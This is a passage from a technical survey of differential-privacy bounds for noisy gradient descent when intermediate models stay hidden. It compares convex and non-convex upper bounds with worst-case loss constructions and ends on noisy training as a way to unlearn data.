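The first term is the error of noiseless gradient descent in continuous time. The second comes from random sampling and the third from the privacy noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the error of real noisy SGD concentrates around this curve as d grows.

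For privacy, they replace the fluctuating error in the diffusion with P_t, which makes the model's distribution Gaussian at every time. If training uses the differing record at time s, the two runs separate there, and the gap between their means then shrinks by the matrix Φ_{t−s}. The Rényi divergence D_λ(s) between the two final Gaussians has an exact formula. Since shuffling makes s uniform over the whole run, of length S = n/d, the privacy loss of the last iterate is at most

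$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\,\log\left(\frac1S\int_0^S \exp\!\Big((\lambda-1)\,\sup D_\lambda(s)\Big)\,ds\right),$$

where the supremum is over the possible pairs of differing records. The same method covers the release of several intermediate models, or of their average.

In simulations with 1,000 parameters and 1,500 records, the privacy loss rose and the error fell, and then both levelled off. More noise lowered the privacy loss but raised the error. Lin and colleagues also compared their unclipped run with clipped runs under Ye and Shokri's bound. The unclipped run had the lowest error, and at similar error its estimated privacy loss was smaller.

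In that comparison, the error curve is proved for the algorithm itself, but the privacy curve is a plausible approximation. The privacy result is for the diffusion, and applying it to noisy SGD relies on a conjecture that the two have the same distributions in the limit. Even proving the conjecture might not be enough, because Rényi divergence is sensitive to rare outcomes that can have little effect on convergence in distribution. In the diffusion, random variation in the other records also counts as noise that hides the differing record, although differential privacy assumes the attacker knows those other records. For the simulated privacy curves, the researchers searched for bad pairs only among the records in their dataset.

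### One draw of noise in the objective

A trainer can also avoid composition by adding noise only once. In objective perturbation, an older method, the trainer adds a random linear term ⟨z, θ⟩ to the loss and releases the exact minimiser. The usual privacy proof requires that exact minimiser, which a real optimiser never quite reaches. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, prove a guarantee for ordinary gradient descent stopped after T steps:

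$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big(\nabla F(\theta_t)+z\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2I)\ \text{ drawn once}.$$

At the exact minimiser, ∇F(θ) + z = 0, so the released model determines z, and a change of variables gives the density of the output from the density of z. This equation does not hold after finitely many steps, so Watkins and Arora have to show that different values of z still lead to different final models. They do this by comparing training with a simplified version in which the curvature stays fixed at its final value. The error in this comparison eventually shrinks geometrically with T.

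The theorem covers regularised generalised linear models, including logistic regression, with bounded features. The loss must have bounded first and second derivatives, and the second derivative must not change too abruptly. Training uses full batches, a learning rate of at most 1/M and a fixed public starting point, with no clipping or projection. Let G be the most that replacing one record can change the average gradient, and H a bound on the curvature of one record's loss. Once T passes a threshold of order (M/m) log(·), the final model is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every ε ≥ ε₀, with

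$$\delta\le e^{-v^2/2}+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac G\tau\,e^{-\tau^2(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2/(2G^2)},\qquad \varepsilon_0=\frac{G^2}{2\tau^2}+\log\!\Big(1+\frac{H}{nm}\Big)+c_T .$$

The parameter v sets a cut-off for unusually large draws of z, and a larger v raises the required T only slightly. The correction c_T shrinks towards zero with more training, so the guarantee improves and approaches the value for the exact minimiser. The number of parameters does not appear in the privacy bound and affects the threshold only logarithmically.

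This method depends on secrecy far more than DP-SGD does. An attacker who sees the first three models can subtract one update from the next:

$$\frac{\theta_0-\theta_1}{\eta}-\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{\eta}=\nabla F(\theta_0)-\nabla F(\theta_1).$$

The noise cancels completely, so an attacker who knows the other records can compute the right-hand side with and without the record in question, and will usually see which version matches. If checkpoints leak, no white-box bound is available. The starting point must not depend on z either. Watkins and Arora construct a case in which a start proportional to z cancels the noise in the final model.

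The worked example is logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 parameters and m = 0.01. With τ = 5G, the theorem requires at least 1,319 steps, and 1,500 steps give ε = 1 at δ = 5.2 × 10⁻⁸. With a more detailed version of the bound, 519 steps are enough for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁷. With 99% probability over the choice of training data, the model's expected regularised loss on new data is within 0.059 of the best possible. For comparison, a model that always predicts even odds has a loss of 0.69.

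## Upper bounds when the loss is not convex or not smooth

The proofs for convex losses rely on gradient steps that never move two models further apart. If the loss is M-smooth but not convex, one step can multiply the distance between two models by as much as

$$c=1+\eta M,$$

because the gradients at the two models can differ by M times their distance. The noise then has to hide a difference that keeps growing. Since 2023 researchers have proved several bounds for this setting, and most of them converge.

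Clipping breaks the argument for convex losses, but it does not weaken the bound here. It maps each gradient to the nearest point of a ball, which never increases the distance between two gradients. Clipped gradients at two models therefore still differ by at most M times the distance between the models, and a gradient step still increases that distance by a factor of at most 1 + ηM.

Most of these papers use the replace definition, so replacing one record can move the model by up to 2u in a step, where u = ηC/b. The noise on each coordinate of the model still has standard deviation σu.

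### Using only the last step's noise

If training projects the model onto a domain of diameter D, a crude bound follows almost at once. Just before the last draw of noise, the two runs are at most cD + 2u apart, so

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2u^2}\,(cD+2u)^2 .$$

Kong and Ribero prove a bound of this form for DP-SGD with clipping and batches in a fixed cycle. They allow a convex regulariser with kinks, and they assume that each record's loss has curvature between −m and M and that η ≤ 1/(2(M + m)). Their expansion factor is

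$$c=\sqrt{1+2\eta m\Big[1+\frac{m}{2(M+m)}\Big]},$$

which approaches 1 as the loss becomes convex. The simpler factor 1 + ηM does not.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, cover random batches and assume only that the loss is M-smooth. They use c = 1 + ηM and split the noise, so that a share β of its variance hides the current gradient and the rest hides the old distance:

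$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{2\lambda q}{\beta\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda c^2D^2}{2(1-\beta)\sigma^2u^2}.$$

Without the projection, their bound grows in proportion to T, as composition does, so hiding the intermediate models gains nothing.

Neither bounded-domain result depends on T, but both bounds are larger than the one from output perturbation, which adds one more draw of noise of the same size to the finished model. Even ignoring the noise added during training, output perturbation gives λD²/(2σ²u²). Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD Without Convexity and Smoothness*, make this objection to Kong and Ribero's result, and it applies equally to Liang and colleagues' result.

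Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.1, C = 20 and noise of standard deviation 0.002 on the average gradient. For their smallest domain, D = 20, the theorem's bound on the Rényi divergence is above 5 × 10⁹ λ. With batches of 100, the composition bound would take about a million passes over the data to grow that large. Their membership attacks gave estimates of ε that levelled off during training and were lower for smaller domains. This matches the theorem's trend, but a bound that large cannot explain why the estimates level off.

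In *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge Even for Non-Convex Losses* (2023), Asoodeh and Diaz assume clipped gradients and a bounded domain, but neither convexity nor smoothness. A second version replaces the projection onto that domain with a regulariser that shrinks the parameters at every step. They work directly with the hockey-stick divergence H_γ instead of tracking a shift, and show that noise contracts the divergence.

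In the simplest form of this argument, a noisy step multiplies H_γ by at most the largest H_γ between two Gaussians whose centres the training step could produce. If those centres can be two noise standard deviations apart, the factor at ε = 1 is 0.51, and old differences fade within a few steps. If they can be ten standard deviations apart, the factor is about 1 − 9 × 10⁻⁷, and old differences take around a million steps to fade. Chien and Li report that Asoodeh and Diaz's bound relies heavily on amplification by subsampling, and that with full batches it becomes the output perturbation bound. According to Kong and Ribero, computing Asoodeh and Diaz's bound also requires solving a minimisation problem numerically, which can be hard in practice.

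### Spreading the removal over many steps

Chien and Li ask whether any bound can be tighter than both composition and output perturbation without assuming convexity. They use the shifted-divergence argument from the convex proofs but let the shift grow by a factor of c at each step.

They begin by tracking how far apart the two runs can be. If the runs are at most Δ_t apart after t steps, then

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\min\{\,c\,\Delta_t+2u,\ \ \Delta_t+2\eta C,\ \ D\,\},\qquad \Delta_0=0.$$

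The middle entry comes from clipping, since two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C however steep the loss is. Altschuler and Talwar's proof for convex losses used D here.

As in that proof, the analysis then concentrates on the last R steps. A share β_j of the noise variance in the j-th of these steps hides the record's current gradient, and the remaining share removes part of the old distance. By then, the old distance may have grown by a factor of c^j. Removing an amount a_j at that point therefore cancels only a_j/c^j of the distance at the start of the R steps. For full batches, the best choice of the a_j gives

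$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2u^2}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{(2u)^2}{\beta_j}+\frac{\Delta_{T-R}^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{R}(1-\beta_j)\,c^{-2j}}\right].$$

The accountant may use whichever R and β_j make this smallest. Once the distance has reached D, one can solve for the β_j by hand, and the plateau is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2u^2}\;\min_R\;\frac{\big(D+2u\sum_{j=1}^{R}c^{-j}\big)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{R}c^{-2j}} .$$

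When c = 1, this is the convex formula with 2u in place of u. When R = 1, it is the crude bound that uses only the last step's noise. The steps in between improve on that bound, and early removals help more because the distance has had less time to grow.

Chien and Li plot an example with M = 1, η = 0.1, C = 2, D = 1 and only five records. The noise on each parameter has standard deviation 1, which corresponds to σ = 25. Here c = 1.1, the best R is 9, and the formulas give:

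| Steps T | Composition | Non-convex loss, final model only | Convex loss, final model only | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.160 λ | 0.160 λ | 0.160 λ | 0.5 λ |
| 86 | 0.275 λ | 0.273 λ | 0.160 λ | 0.5 λ |
| 500 | 1.6 λ | 0.273 λ | 0.160 λ | 0.5 λ |

The answer to their question is yes, at least in this example, because the non-convex bound drops below the composition bound at step 86 and stays at a little over half the output perturbation value.

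Five records is a very small dataset, though, and the comparison gets much worse as n grows. The sum of the c^(−2j) never exceeds 1/(c² − 1), however many steps it includes, so the plateau is always at least

$$\frac{\lambda\,(c^2-1)\,D^2}{2\sigma^2u^2}.$$

The plateau can therefore be below the output perturbation bound only if c² < 2, which means ηM < 0.41. Composition also gives the smaller bound for at least the first (c² − 1)(D/2u)² full-batch steps, and this number grows with the square of the dataset size. With 50,000 records and η = C = M = D = 1, it is about 1.9 billion steps, compared with 100,000 for a convex loss with the same constants.

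Chien and Li also criticise Kong and Ribero's bound because it does not go to zero as the dataset grows. With fixed noise on the weights, Chien and Li's non-convex plateau doesn't either. Their result looks better only because they can use the composition bound instead, which does go to zero as the dataset grows, for any fixed number of steps.

In the logistic regression example from the convex proofs, the bound levelled off after 40,000 steps at ε = 4.4. With the same settings but a non-convex loss, c would be 1 + 2 × ¼ = 1.5. Even under the more favourable add/remove definition, the bound would then level off no earlier than 125 million steps, at an ε of about 1,800.

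For small batches, Chien and Li cover sampling without replacement and shuffled cycles. When the batches are known, each use of the record within the last R steps still adds at least as much to the privacy bound as it would under composition. They can also average over random shuffles, but they have no numerically stable way to compute the result exactly.

### Losses with kinks

Smoothness fails wherever a gradient jumps or changes infinitely fast. Chien and Li weaken it to a Hölder condition,

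$$\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)-\nabla\ell(\theta')\rVert\le M\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^{p},\qquad 0<p\le1,$$

where p = 1 is ordinary smoothness. For example, a one-parameter loss whose gradient is |θ|^(1/3) satisfies this with p = ⅓, although no finite smoothness constant exists at zero.

A distance x can now become x + ηMx^p in one step. A version of the contraction lemma holds with this function in place of multiplication by c, and the rest of the argument still works. The best shifts no longer have a closed formula, so a program has to search for them. Any feasible shifts it finds give a valid bound, even if they are not the best.

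As p approaches 0, the condition requires only that two gradients differ by at most a constant. Clipping guarantees this for every network, with constant 2C, but Chien and Li show that in this limit the new bound reduces to the smaller of the composition and output perturbation bounds. The new bound improves on both only when the gradient has some continuity, so it does not conflict with worst-case losses whose gradients jump.

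To see whether p below 1 can help, they trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. They sampled 100 points near each set of weights along the training path and took M to be the largest ratio they found over 20 starting points. Allowing p < 1 can improve the resulting bound, but the bound worsens again when p is too small. They call this a proof of concept and do not claim that networks satisfy the condition in general. An M measured this way is only a lower bound on the true M, so it does not support a guarantee.

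For convex losses with kinks, the optimisation over shifts has an exact solution. Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán (2025), in *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm*, describe each gradient step by a modulus of continuity, a function φ such that models at distance z end up at most φ(z) apart. For a convex loss with gradients of length at most L,

$$\varphi(z)=\sqrt{z^2+h},\qquad h=(2\eta L)^2 .$$

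Two models on opposite sides of a kink can thus jump 2ηL apart even if they were almost touching, but a large distance hardly grows. If two runs start D apart and make the same R updates, with noise of standard deviation s per coordinate, the smallest bound that the shift argument can give is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2s^2}\Big(\frac{D^2}{R}+h\sum_{t=1}^{R}\frac1t\Big).$$

Bravo and colleagues combine this with amplification by subsampling for unclipped Noisy-SGD on a bounded domain. They assume a convex loss that satisfies the Hölder condition, independent random batches, σ above 8√2 and a restricted range of λ. With R̄ = Dn/(4ηL), rounded up, they obtain

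$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{16\lambda q^2}{\sigma^2}\,\min\{T,\ 2\bar R+V\},$$

$$V=\Big(\frac{2\bar R}{D}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{\eta M}{2}\Big)^{\frac{2}{1-p}}\;\frac{1-p}{1+p}\;\ln(e\bar R).$$

V is the term added to the bound because the loss is not smooth. In the paper's plots for 1,000 records, the bound for p ≥ 0.7 is almost the same as for a smooth loss. At p = 0, where the gradient may jump, V is about (n²/4) ln(eR̄). With 1,000 records, L = D = 1 and η = 0.01, this delays the start of the plateau by 2.8 million steps, when it would otherwise start at 50,000.

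The extra term is so large because every record's loss can have a kink, not only that of the record in question, and together these kinks can push the two runs apart. Bravo and colleagues solve the shift problem exactly, so a better choice of shifts cannot tighten the bound, but a different proof technique might. The final model may leak less than their bound.

They also study some non-convex smooth losses that pull distant models together. For these losses, they prove how quickly the starting point's effect on training fades, but their privacy theorem covers only convex losses.

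### Fixed cycles without a bounded domain

Without a bounded domain, Kong and Ribero's bound grows with the number of passes, but each pass can add less than under composition. Suppose the trainer makes E passes over l batches, and a gradient step multiplies distances by at most a. Then

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{4\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,(1+E\,\vartheta),\qquad \vartheta=\frac{1}{1+a^{-2}+\dots+a^{-2(l-1)}} .$$

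The fraction ϑ measures how much of one use of the record remains detectable after the noise added over a whole pass. It also governed the earlier example of gradient descent on a hilltop, and it is always at least 1 − 1/a².

Composition gives 2λE/σ² for the same run, so the new bound is smaller only if ϑ is below ½. With clipping, Kong and Ribero's factor a is at least √2, so ϑ is above ½. Over whole passes, their theorem for clipped training therefore never improves on composition.

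Without clipping, a is the smaller factor c from the bounded-domain theorem. If m = M, the loss is as far from convex as its smoothness allows. In that case, over a long run with many batches per pass, a learning rate of 1/(4M) reduces the Rényi divergence by about 23%, and a rate of 0.01/M reduces it by about 95%. But dropping clipping requires bounded gradients, which ordinary networks do not guarantee.

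There is a way around this. Kong and Ribero mention the factor 1 + ηM only in passing, because it does not approach 1 for nearly convex losses, but clipping leaves it unchanged. Using it in the shift argument gives

$$D_\lambda(\theta_T\,\|\,\theta'_T)\le\frac{2\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\big(1+(E-1)\,\vartheta\big),\qquad a=1+\eta M .$$

With 100 passes of 500 batches and ηM = 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 3, compared with 100 under composition. At ηM = 1 it is 75. Hiding the intermediate models can therefore tighten the privacy bound for a clipped, non-convex run if the trainer knows M and uses a learning rate far below 1/M. The composition factor of 100 assumes known batches, however. If the trainer instead samples every batch independently, the factor for composition is only about 0.2 at high noise levels.

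### Training from loss values alone

Computing a clipped gradient for every record takes a lot of memory, which zeroth-order optimisation avoids by not computing gradients. The trainer moves the weights slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction, compares the two losses, and steps along that direction in proportion to the difference. Researchers have used private versions of this method to fine-tune models with more than 60 billion parameters.

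*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) proves the first convergent privacy bound for the final model of a zeroth-order method. Existing private versions add noise only along the chosen direction, because the record can affect the step only in that direction. This preserves accuracy, but the shift argument needs noise in every direction to hide a difference from earlier steps. Chien, Chen and Li therefore add noise both along the chosen direction and in every direction, keeping the total variance fixed.

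A step along a few random directions usually expands distances only slightly but occasionally a lot. The shifted-divergence lemmas require an expansion factor that always holds, so the proof instead uses a third run that moves from one real run towards the other, much as shifted interpolation does. The third run ends at exactly the same model as the run it moves towards, except with a small probability δ_f, which is added to the usual δ in the final guarantee.

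The theorem assumes that the losses are M-smooth with gradients of length at most Δ, and that the weights are projected onto a ball of radius r. For strongly convex losses, the bound stops growing after on the order of Mrn√d/(KΔ) steps, where d is the number of parameters and K is the number of directions per step. Using more mutually perpendicular directions lowers the plateau. Standard composition shows no such benefit. The main result assumes full batches, and an extension covers sampling without replacement.

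For non-convex losses there is no closed formula, but the expansion again sets a minimum for the plateau. With M = Δ = r = 1, 50,000 records, 200 directions and η = K/M, the composition bound stays below this minimum for roughly the first 100 million steps. Chien and colleagues say their guarantee is not ready for direct use in fine-tuning language models.

### What a trainer would have to know

| Analysis | Clipping | Batches | Domain | Constants needed | Convergent? |
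|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asoodeh and Diaz | Yes | Random | Bounded, or parameters shrink at each step | Diameter or strength of shrinkage | Yes |
| Kong and Ribero | Optional | Fixed cycle | Bounded | M, m, D | Yes |
| Kong and Ribero | Optional | Fixed cycle | Any | M, m | No, grows with passes |
| Chien and Li | Yes, for non-convex losses | Full, without replacement, or shuffled cycle | Bounded | M, p, D | Yes |
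| Bravo and colleagues (convex losses only) | No | Independent random | Bounded | L, M, p, D | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Random | Bounded | M, D | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | Random | Unbounded | M | No, grows with steps |
| Chien and colleagues | Of loss differences; gradients must also be bounded | Full or without replacement | Ball | M, Δ, r | Yes |

In October 2026, Watkins and Arora still cited Chien and Li's paper for non-convex losses.

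A convergent bound helps a neural network only if its plateau is lower than what composition already gives, which is often an ε between 1 and 8. Take ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, or μ = 1.67. Chien and Li's plateau can be that low only if

$$D\;\le\;\frac{1.67\,\sigma u}{\sqrt{c^2-1}} .$$

At ηM = 0.1, the domain can then be at most 3.6 times as wide as the noise that one step adds to a single parameter. Each parameter receives its own noise, so in a network with a million parameters, one step's noise vector has a length of about 1,000σu, around 270 times the width of the domain. The projection would leave almost nothing of the previous model after each step, so training could not build on earlier progress.

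ηM would have to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the domain to be even as wide as one noise vector. Sampling the batches at random does not help, because it reduces only the privacy loss from the record's current gradient, not the privacy loss from removing the old distance. The crude bounds that use only the last step's noise are worse still. The simple contraction argument also fails on such a domain, because noise barely contracts H_γ when two models can be hundreds of standard deviations apart.

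The expansion bound for fixed cycles is the most promising of these results for a clipped network because it avoids the domain problem. But it still requires M, which nobody knows for an ordinary network. Even with a valid M, a trainer who can sample batches independently will usually get a smaller ε from composition. So none of these analyses gives a usable improvement for an ordinary neural network at realistic settings.

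Chien and Li think part of the trouble comes from treating all the weights as one long vector, which makes the constants large even when each layer is well behaved. They point to networks whose design limits each layer's gradients, so that no clipping is needed. Analyzing each layer of these networks separately has already given a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy under standard accounting. Nobody has yet extended this layer-by-layer analysis to the hidden-state model, and Chien and Li conjecture that practical bounds will need something like it.

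## Losses for which hiding the intermediate models gains nothing

Every bound so far that improves on composition restricts the loss, the learning rate or the domain, and for large batches some such restriction is unavoidable. In 2024 three research groups constructed losses that preserve the evidence from early training until the end, so an attacker who sees only θ_T can do as well as one who saw every step.

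### A running total in the higher digits

A white-box attacker doesn't need to keep every intermediate model. After the usual subtraction and rescaling, each step yields one noisy value v, which is pure noise if the record was not in the batch and noise plus 1 if it was. The best possible test gives each value a score,

$$L(v)=\log\!\Big(1-q+q\,e^{(2v-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\Big),$$

adds up the scores, and guesses "used" if the total exceeds a threshold. Annamalai constructs a one-parameter loss whose gradient computes this total during training, with η = C = 1.

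The parameter stores two numbers at once. Its higher digits hold the total so far, multiplied by 1,000 and rounded to a multiple of 10, and the remainder is the latest noisy value. Suppose that σ = 1, q = 0.1 and the parameter stands at 121.6. One step then goes as follows:

1. Rounding to the nearest 10 gives 120, so the total so far is 0.12 and the latest value is v = 1.6.
2. The score of that value is L(1.6) = 0.183. The gradient function rounds it up to 0.19 and encodes it as 190.
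3. The gradients in the batch together move the parameter by 190 − 1.6 = 188.4, to exactly 310. This adds the score to the total and erases the raw value.
4. DP-SGD adds fresh noise, say −0.4, which leaves 309.6. If the record is in this batch, the result is 310.6 instead.

After training, the attacker applies the same function once more to θ_T to score the last value, then divides by 1,000. The result is the white-box attacker's total, apart from rounding. Rounding to the nearest 10 works as long as the noisy value stays within 5 of zero, which it almost always does at σ = 1. For larger σ, the total has to be stored in higher digits.

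Clipping limits each record's gradient to length 1, so no single record could move the parameter by 188. Annamalai therefore divides the move equally among the expected number of records in the batch. The test dataset has 10 billion records, all equal to zero, so at q = 0.1 each record in the batch contributes about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

The dataset has to be this large partly because random batches vary in size. If a batch is expected to contain a billion records, its actual size typically differs by about 30,000, which changes the move by 0.006. If it is expected to contain 1,000, the difference is typically about 30, which changes the move by 5.7 and can corrupt the stored total.

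The neighbouring dataset has one extra record, equal to 1. Annamalai ran DP-SGD 5,000 times on each dataset, with noise set for white-box ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The tests used either 100 steps at q = 0.1 or 1,024 steps at q = 0.01. In every case the ε estimated from the final model alone, averaged over five repetitions, matched the white-box value. Annamalai also compared whole trade-off curves. At σ = 0.5, q = 0.01 and 1,024 steps, the measured curve followed the white-box prediction, whereas a linear loss would leak much less from its final model than from all the models together.

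Annamalai computed no confidence intervals, so these estimates are not certified lower bounds, and some slightly exceed the proven upper bound. Without assuming a shape for the trade-off curve, even 5,000 perfect guesses on each dataset could certify an ε of at most about 7.2 at 95% confidence, so the match at ε = 10 also relies on the predicted curve. But the case for this construction rests mainly on its design, since the final model visibly contains the optimal test statistic. The runs mainly confirm that rounding and varying batch sizes have little effect.

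Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so using a degenerate dataset of 10 billion zeros doesn't invalidate the result. It does make the experiment uninformative about training on real data.

### A separate coordinate for every step

Steinke and colleagues store the history in separate coordinates instead of adding it up. At each step, their regularizer multiplies every coordinate of the model by a large factor a and moves it one place along, which leaves the first coordinate at zero, ready for new data. The canary's gradient is 1 in the first coordinate and zero elsewhere, and all other records have zero gradients.

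At the end of training, the first coordinate holds the last step, the second holds the step before it, and so on. Write A_t = 1 if the canary was in batch t and 0 otherwise. With η = 1, and up to sign, dividing the i-th coordinate by a^(i−1) gives

$$A_{T-i+1}+\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{-2i}}{1-a^{-2}}\right).$$

With a = 10, the noise variance in each coordinate is never more than about 1% above σ², because each value has grown so much that later noise hardly affects it. The attacker can therefore recover nearly the same noisy values as someone who saw every step. With a = 1, the i-th coordinate would instead have collected i full draws of noise.

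The regularizer can do this because its gradient contains no private data, so DP-SGD does not clip it. However, no smooth regularizer has exactly this gradient, because its matrix of second derivatives would have to be symmetric, and the matrix for a one-way shift is not. Steinke and colleagues allow discontinuous regularizers and treat their gradients as arbitrary. The stored numbers also grow quickly. With a = 10, they exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number within about 40 steps.

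Their other construction needs no regularizer, because the other training records preserve the evidence instead. The model has one coordinate for each step, plus a counter that tracks the step number. If the canary is in batch i, its gradient adds 1 to coordinate i. The ordinary records, which Steinke and colleagues call repeaters, have gradients that do three things:

- They cancel the noise that has built up in coordinates not yet written.
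- They compare the most recently written coordinate with a threshold and replace it with a large positive or negative number.
- They keep refreshing the older entries, so that noise cannot change their signs.

The batch must be large enough that clipping doesn't limit the changes the repeaters make. Steinke and colleagues simulated this training 100,000 times and tested the final parameters for the canary. The resulting lower bound on ε matched the standard white-box value. The design doesn't guarantee this experimental match, because reducing each noisy value to a yes or no discards some evidence that Annamalai's running total keeps. Steinke and colleagues call the example highly artificial and think it unlikely to reflect real training.

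### A single gradient that later steps reinforce

In those constructions, the record can enter many batches. Cebere and colleagues instead study a record used only at the first step. When the loss is convex, this is the case where later noise helps most. For example, with constant gradients, the record's μ falls to a fifth of its original value after 25 steps.

Their attacker chooses the loss landscape before training and sees nothing until the end. The canary contributes a gradient of full length C at step 1. From then on, the sum of the other records' gradients depends only on which side of a threshold the model is. The threshold lies halfway between the average positions with and without the canary. Above it, all b records in the batch push upwards as hard as clipping allows, and below it they all push downwards. In units where the canary moves the model by 1, each later step is

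$$x_{t+1}=x_t\pm b+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

with a plus sign if x_t > ½ and a minus sign otherwise.

The total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. Once a run is far from the threshold, it is very unlikely to return. The ratio b/σ of push to noise in the early steps determines how much evidence survives.

Cebere and colleagues measured leakage after each of 25 steps for batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Their main results use σ = 1 and σ = 8, and an appendix covers the values in between:

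| Batch size relative to noise | Leakage from the final model | Gain from hiding the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Large (b = 16 at every σ from 1 to 8) | Stays at the white-box value | None |
| Small (such as b = 1 at σ = 8) | Falls at first, then levels off above zero | Partial |

A rough continuous-time calculation gives the same pattern. At σ = 8, the side on which a run ends up preserves about a quarter of the original μ for b = 1 and more than 90% for b = 16, however long training continues. The calculation is a useful check because the equations printed in the paper divide every step except the first by the batch size. If the experiments did too, later noise would be too weak at large batch sizes, which would explain part of the measured match.

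Converting μ to ε also needs some care. At σ = 1, an attacker who learned only the side would guess correctly 69% of the time. This rules out any μ below 1, and μ = 1 converts to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. But the side alone is only a noisy yes or no, with an ε of 0.81. The figure of 4.4 assumes that the whole trade-off curve is Gaussian. Cebere and colleagues compared the curves at σ = 4 and found the difference negligible. Annamalai's construction supports the claim about ε more directly, since it keeps the strength of the evidence as well as its direction.

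Cebere and colleagues reply to Annamalai that the running-total construction implicitly assumes a large batch relative to the noise, so it does not account for the possible gain from hiding the intermediate models when batches are small. They are right, because the construction only works if many records together move the parameter.

The paper describes small batches as an important case in practice, but "small" here means a batch size of at most a few times σ. Its own image classifiers used batches of 128 with σ = 4, a ratio of 32. For VaultGemma the ratio is about 850,000. So most real training runs are well inside the range where a worst-case loss can cancel all of the gain from hiding the intermediate models.

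It is also unclear whether small batches guarantee any gain. For two steps, Cebere and colleagues checked numerically that theirs is the best threshold, but they did not compare it with other kinds of loss landscapes, which might preserve more evidence.

### Why the upper bounds still hold

These constructions do not contradict the proved upper bounds. For each proof, they either break an assumption or make one of its constants so large that the bound is useless:

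| Proof | What it requires | What happens for these losses |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and strongly convex losses | Gradient steps that never move two models further apart | Some steps turn small differences into large ones |
| Smooth non-convex losses | A finite smoothness constant M, and a bounded domain for a plateau | The gradient jumps at a threshold; smoothing out the jump gives a very large M |
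| Chien and Li, some non-smooth losses | A Hölder continuous gradient, which cannot jump, and a bounded domain | The gradient jumps, so the theorem does not apply |
| Asoodeh and Diaz | Clipping and a bounded domain | The domain must be so wide that noise erases almost nothing |

Chien and Li say that Annamalai's result does not contradict theirs. But a continuous gradient alone would not be enough to get a better bound. Cebere and colleagues note that their example does not depend on the jump in the gradient, which suitable scaling can remove.

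Suppose the push in their example changes gradually from −b to +b over a distance equal to one step's noise. The smoothness constant is then finite, with ηM = 2b/σ, and a step can multiply distances by c = 1 + 2b/σ. For a record used once, the shift argument gives a Rényi bound that is at least a fraction 1 − 1/c² of the white-box value. At σ = 8, this fraction is 96% for b = 16 (c = 5) and 36% for b = 1 (c = 1.25). Both this upper bound and the leakage in the experiments therefore depend on the ratio of batch size to noise.

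Asoodeh and Diaz's proof makes no assumption about continuity, so it applies even to Annamalai's loss if the parameter stays in a bounded interval. An interval 10,000 units wide is enough to store totals between −5 and 5. Their theorem states that

$$\delta\;\le\;q h\,\frac{1-[(1-q)h]^T}{1-(1-q)h},$$

where h is the largest fraction of the old difference that can survive one step's noise. At σ = 1 this interval is 10,000 noise standard deviations wide, and h differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound then becomes 1 − (1 − q)^T, which is simply the probability that the record enters at least one batch. For 100 steps at q = 0.1, this is 0.99997. A guarantee with that δ is true but worthless.

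Asoodeh and Diaz's other version, which shrinks the weights at every step instead of projecting them, may not help either. They say it is unclear whether its bound converges as training continues.

### What this leaves open for ordinary networks

For large batches, no theorem that covers every loss can give a smaller ε than white-box accounting. Assuming that the loss is smooth helps only if the bound gets worse as M grows, because a smooth loss can approximate a jump closely enough to preserve almost as much evidence. A useful theorem therefore needs a condition that excludes such losses and that a trainer can check.

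Annamalai leaves open whether hiding the intermediate models also gains nothing for networks with common choices such as ReLU units and cross-entropy loss. These networks may have some unknown property that makes hiding the models worthwhile. Modi and colleagues note that the standard bounds may overestimate leakage when an attacker cannot control gradients directly.

The constructions require the canary to produce a strong, consistent gradient and the gradients of the other records to preserve or amplify its effect. It is not obvious that these two conditions occur together in practice. Cebere and colleagues cite Feng and Tramèr's work on "privacy backdoors", which meets the first condition. With a specially designed architecture and starting weights, a well-chosen input produces gradients concentrated almost entirely in one coordinate throughout training. Cebere and colleagues think it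 unlikely that the same input could also steer the gradients of genuine records the way their threshold does. When they audited networks on real data, with the canary in only some of the steps, they found less leakage than white-box accounting allows.

Backdoors give the worst case some practical relevance. A trainer who fine-tunes a downloaded model uses an architecture and starting weights that someone else chose, and that supplier could deliberately design them to make the loss badly behaved. A privacy bound that holds only for well-behaved losses would not protect against this, but white-box accounting would, because it makes no assumption about the loss.

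### Noisy training as a way to unlearn

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a model already trained on it, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. Retraining from scratch without the record works but takes a lot of computation. A faster approach is to continue training on the remaining records with added noise, in the hope that the noise will eventually hide the deleted record's contribution. The situation is the same in Cebere and colleagues' example, where the record is used early and never again.

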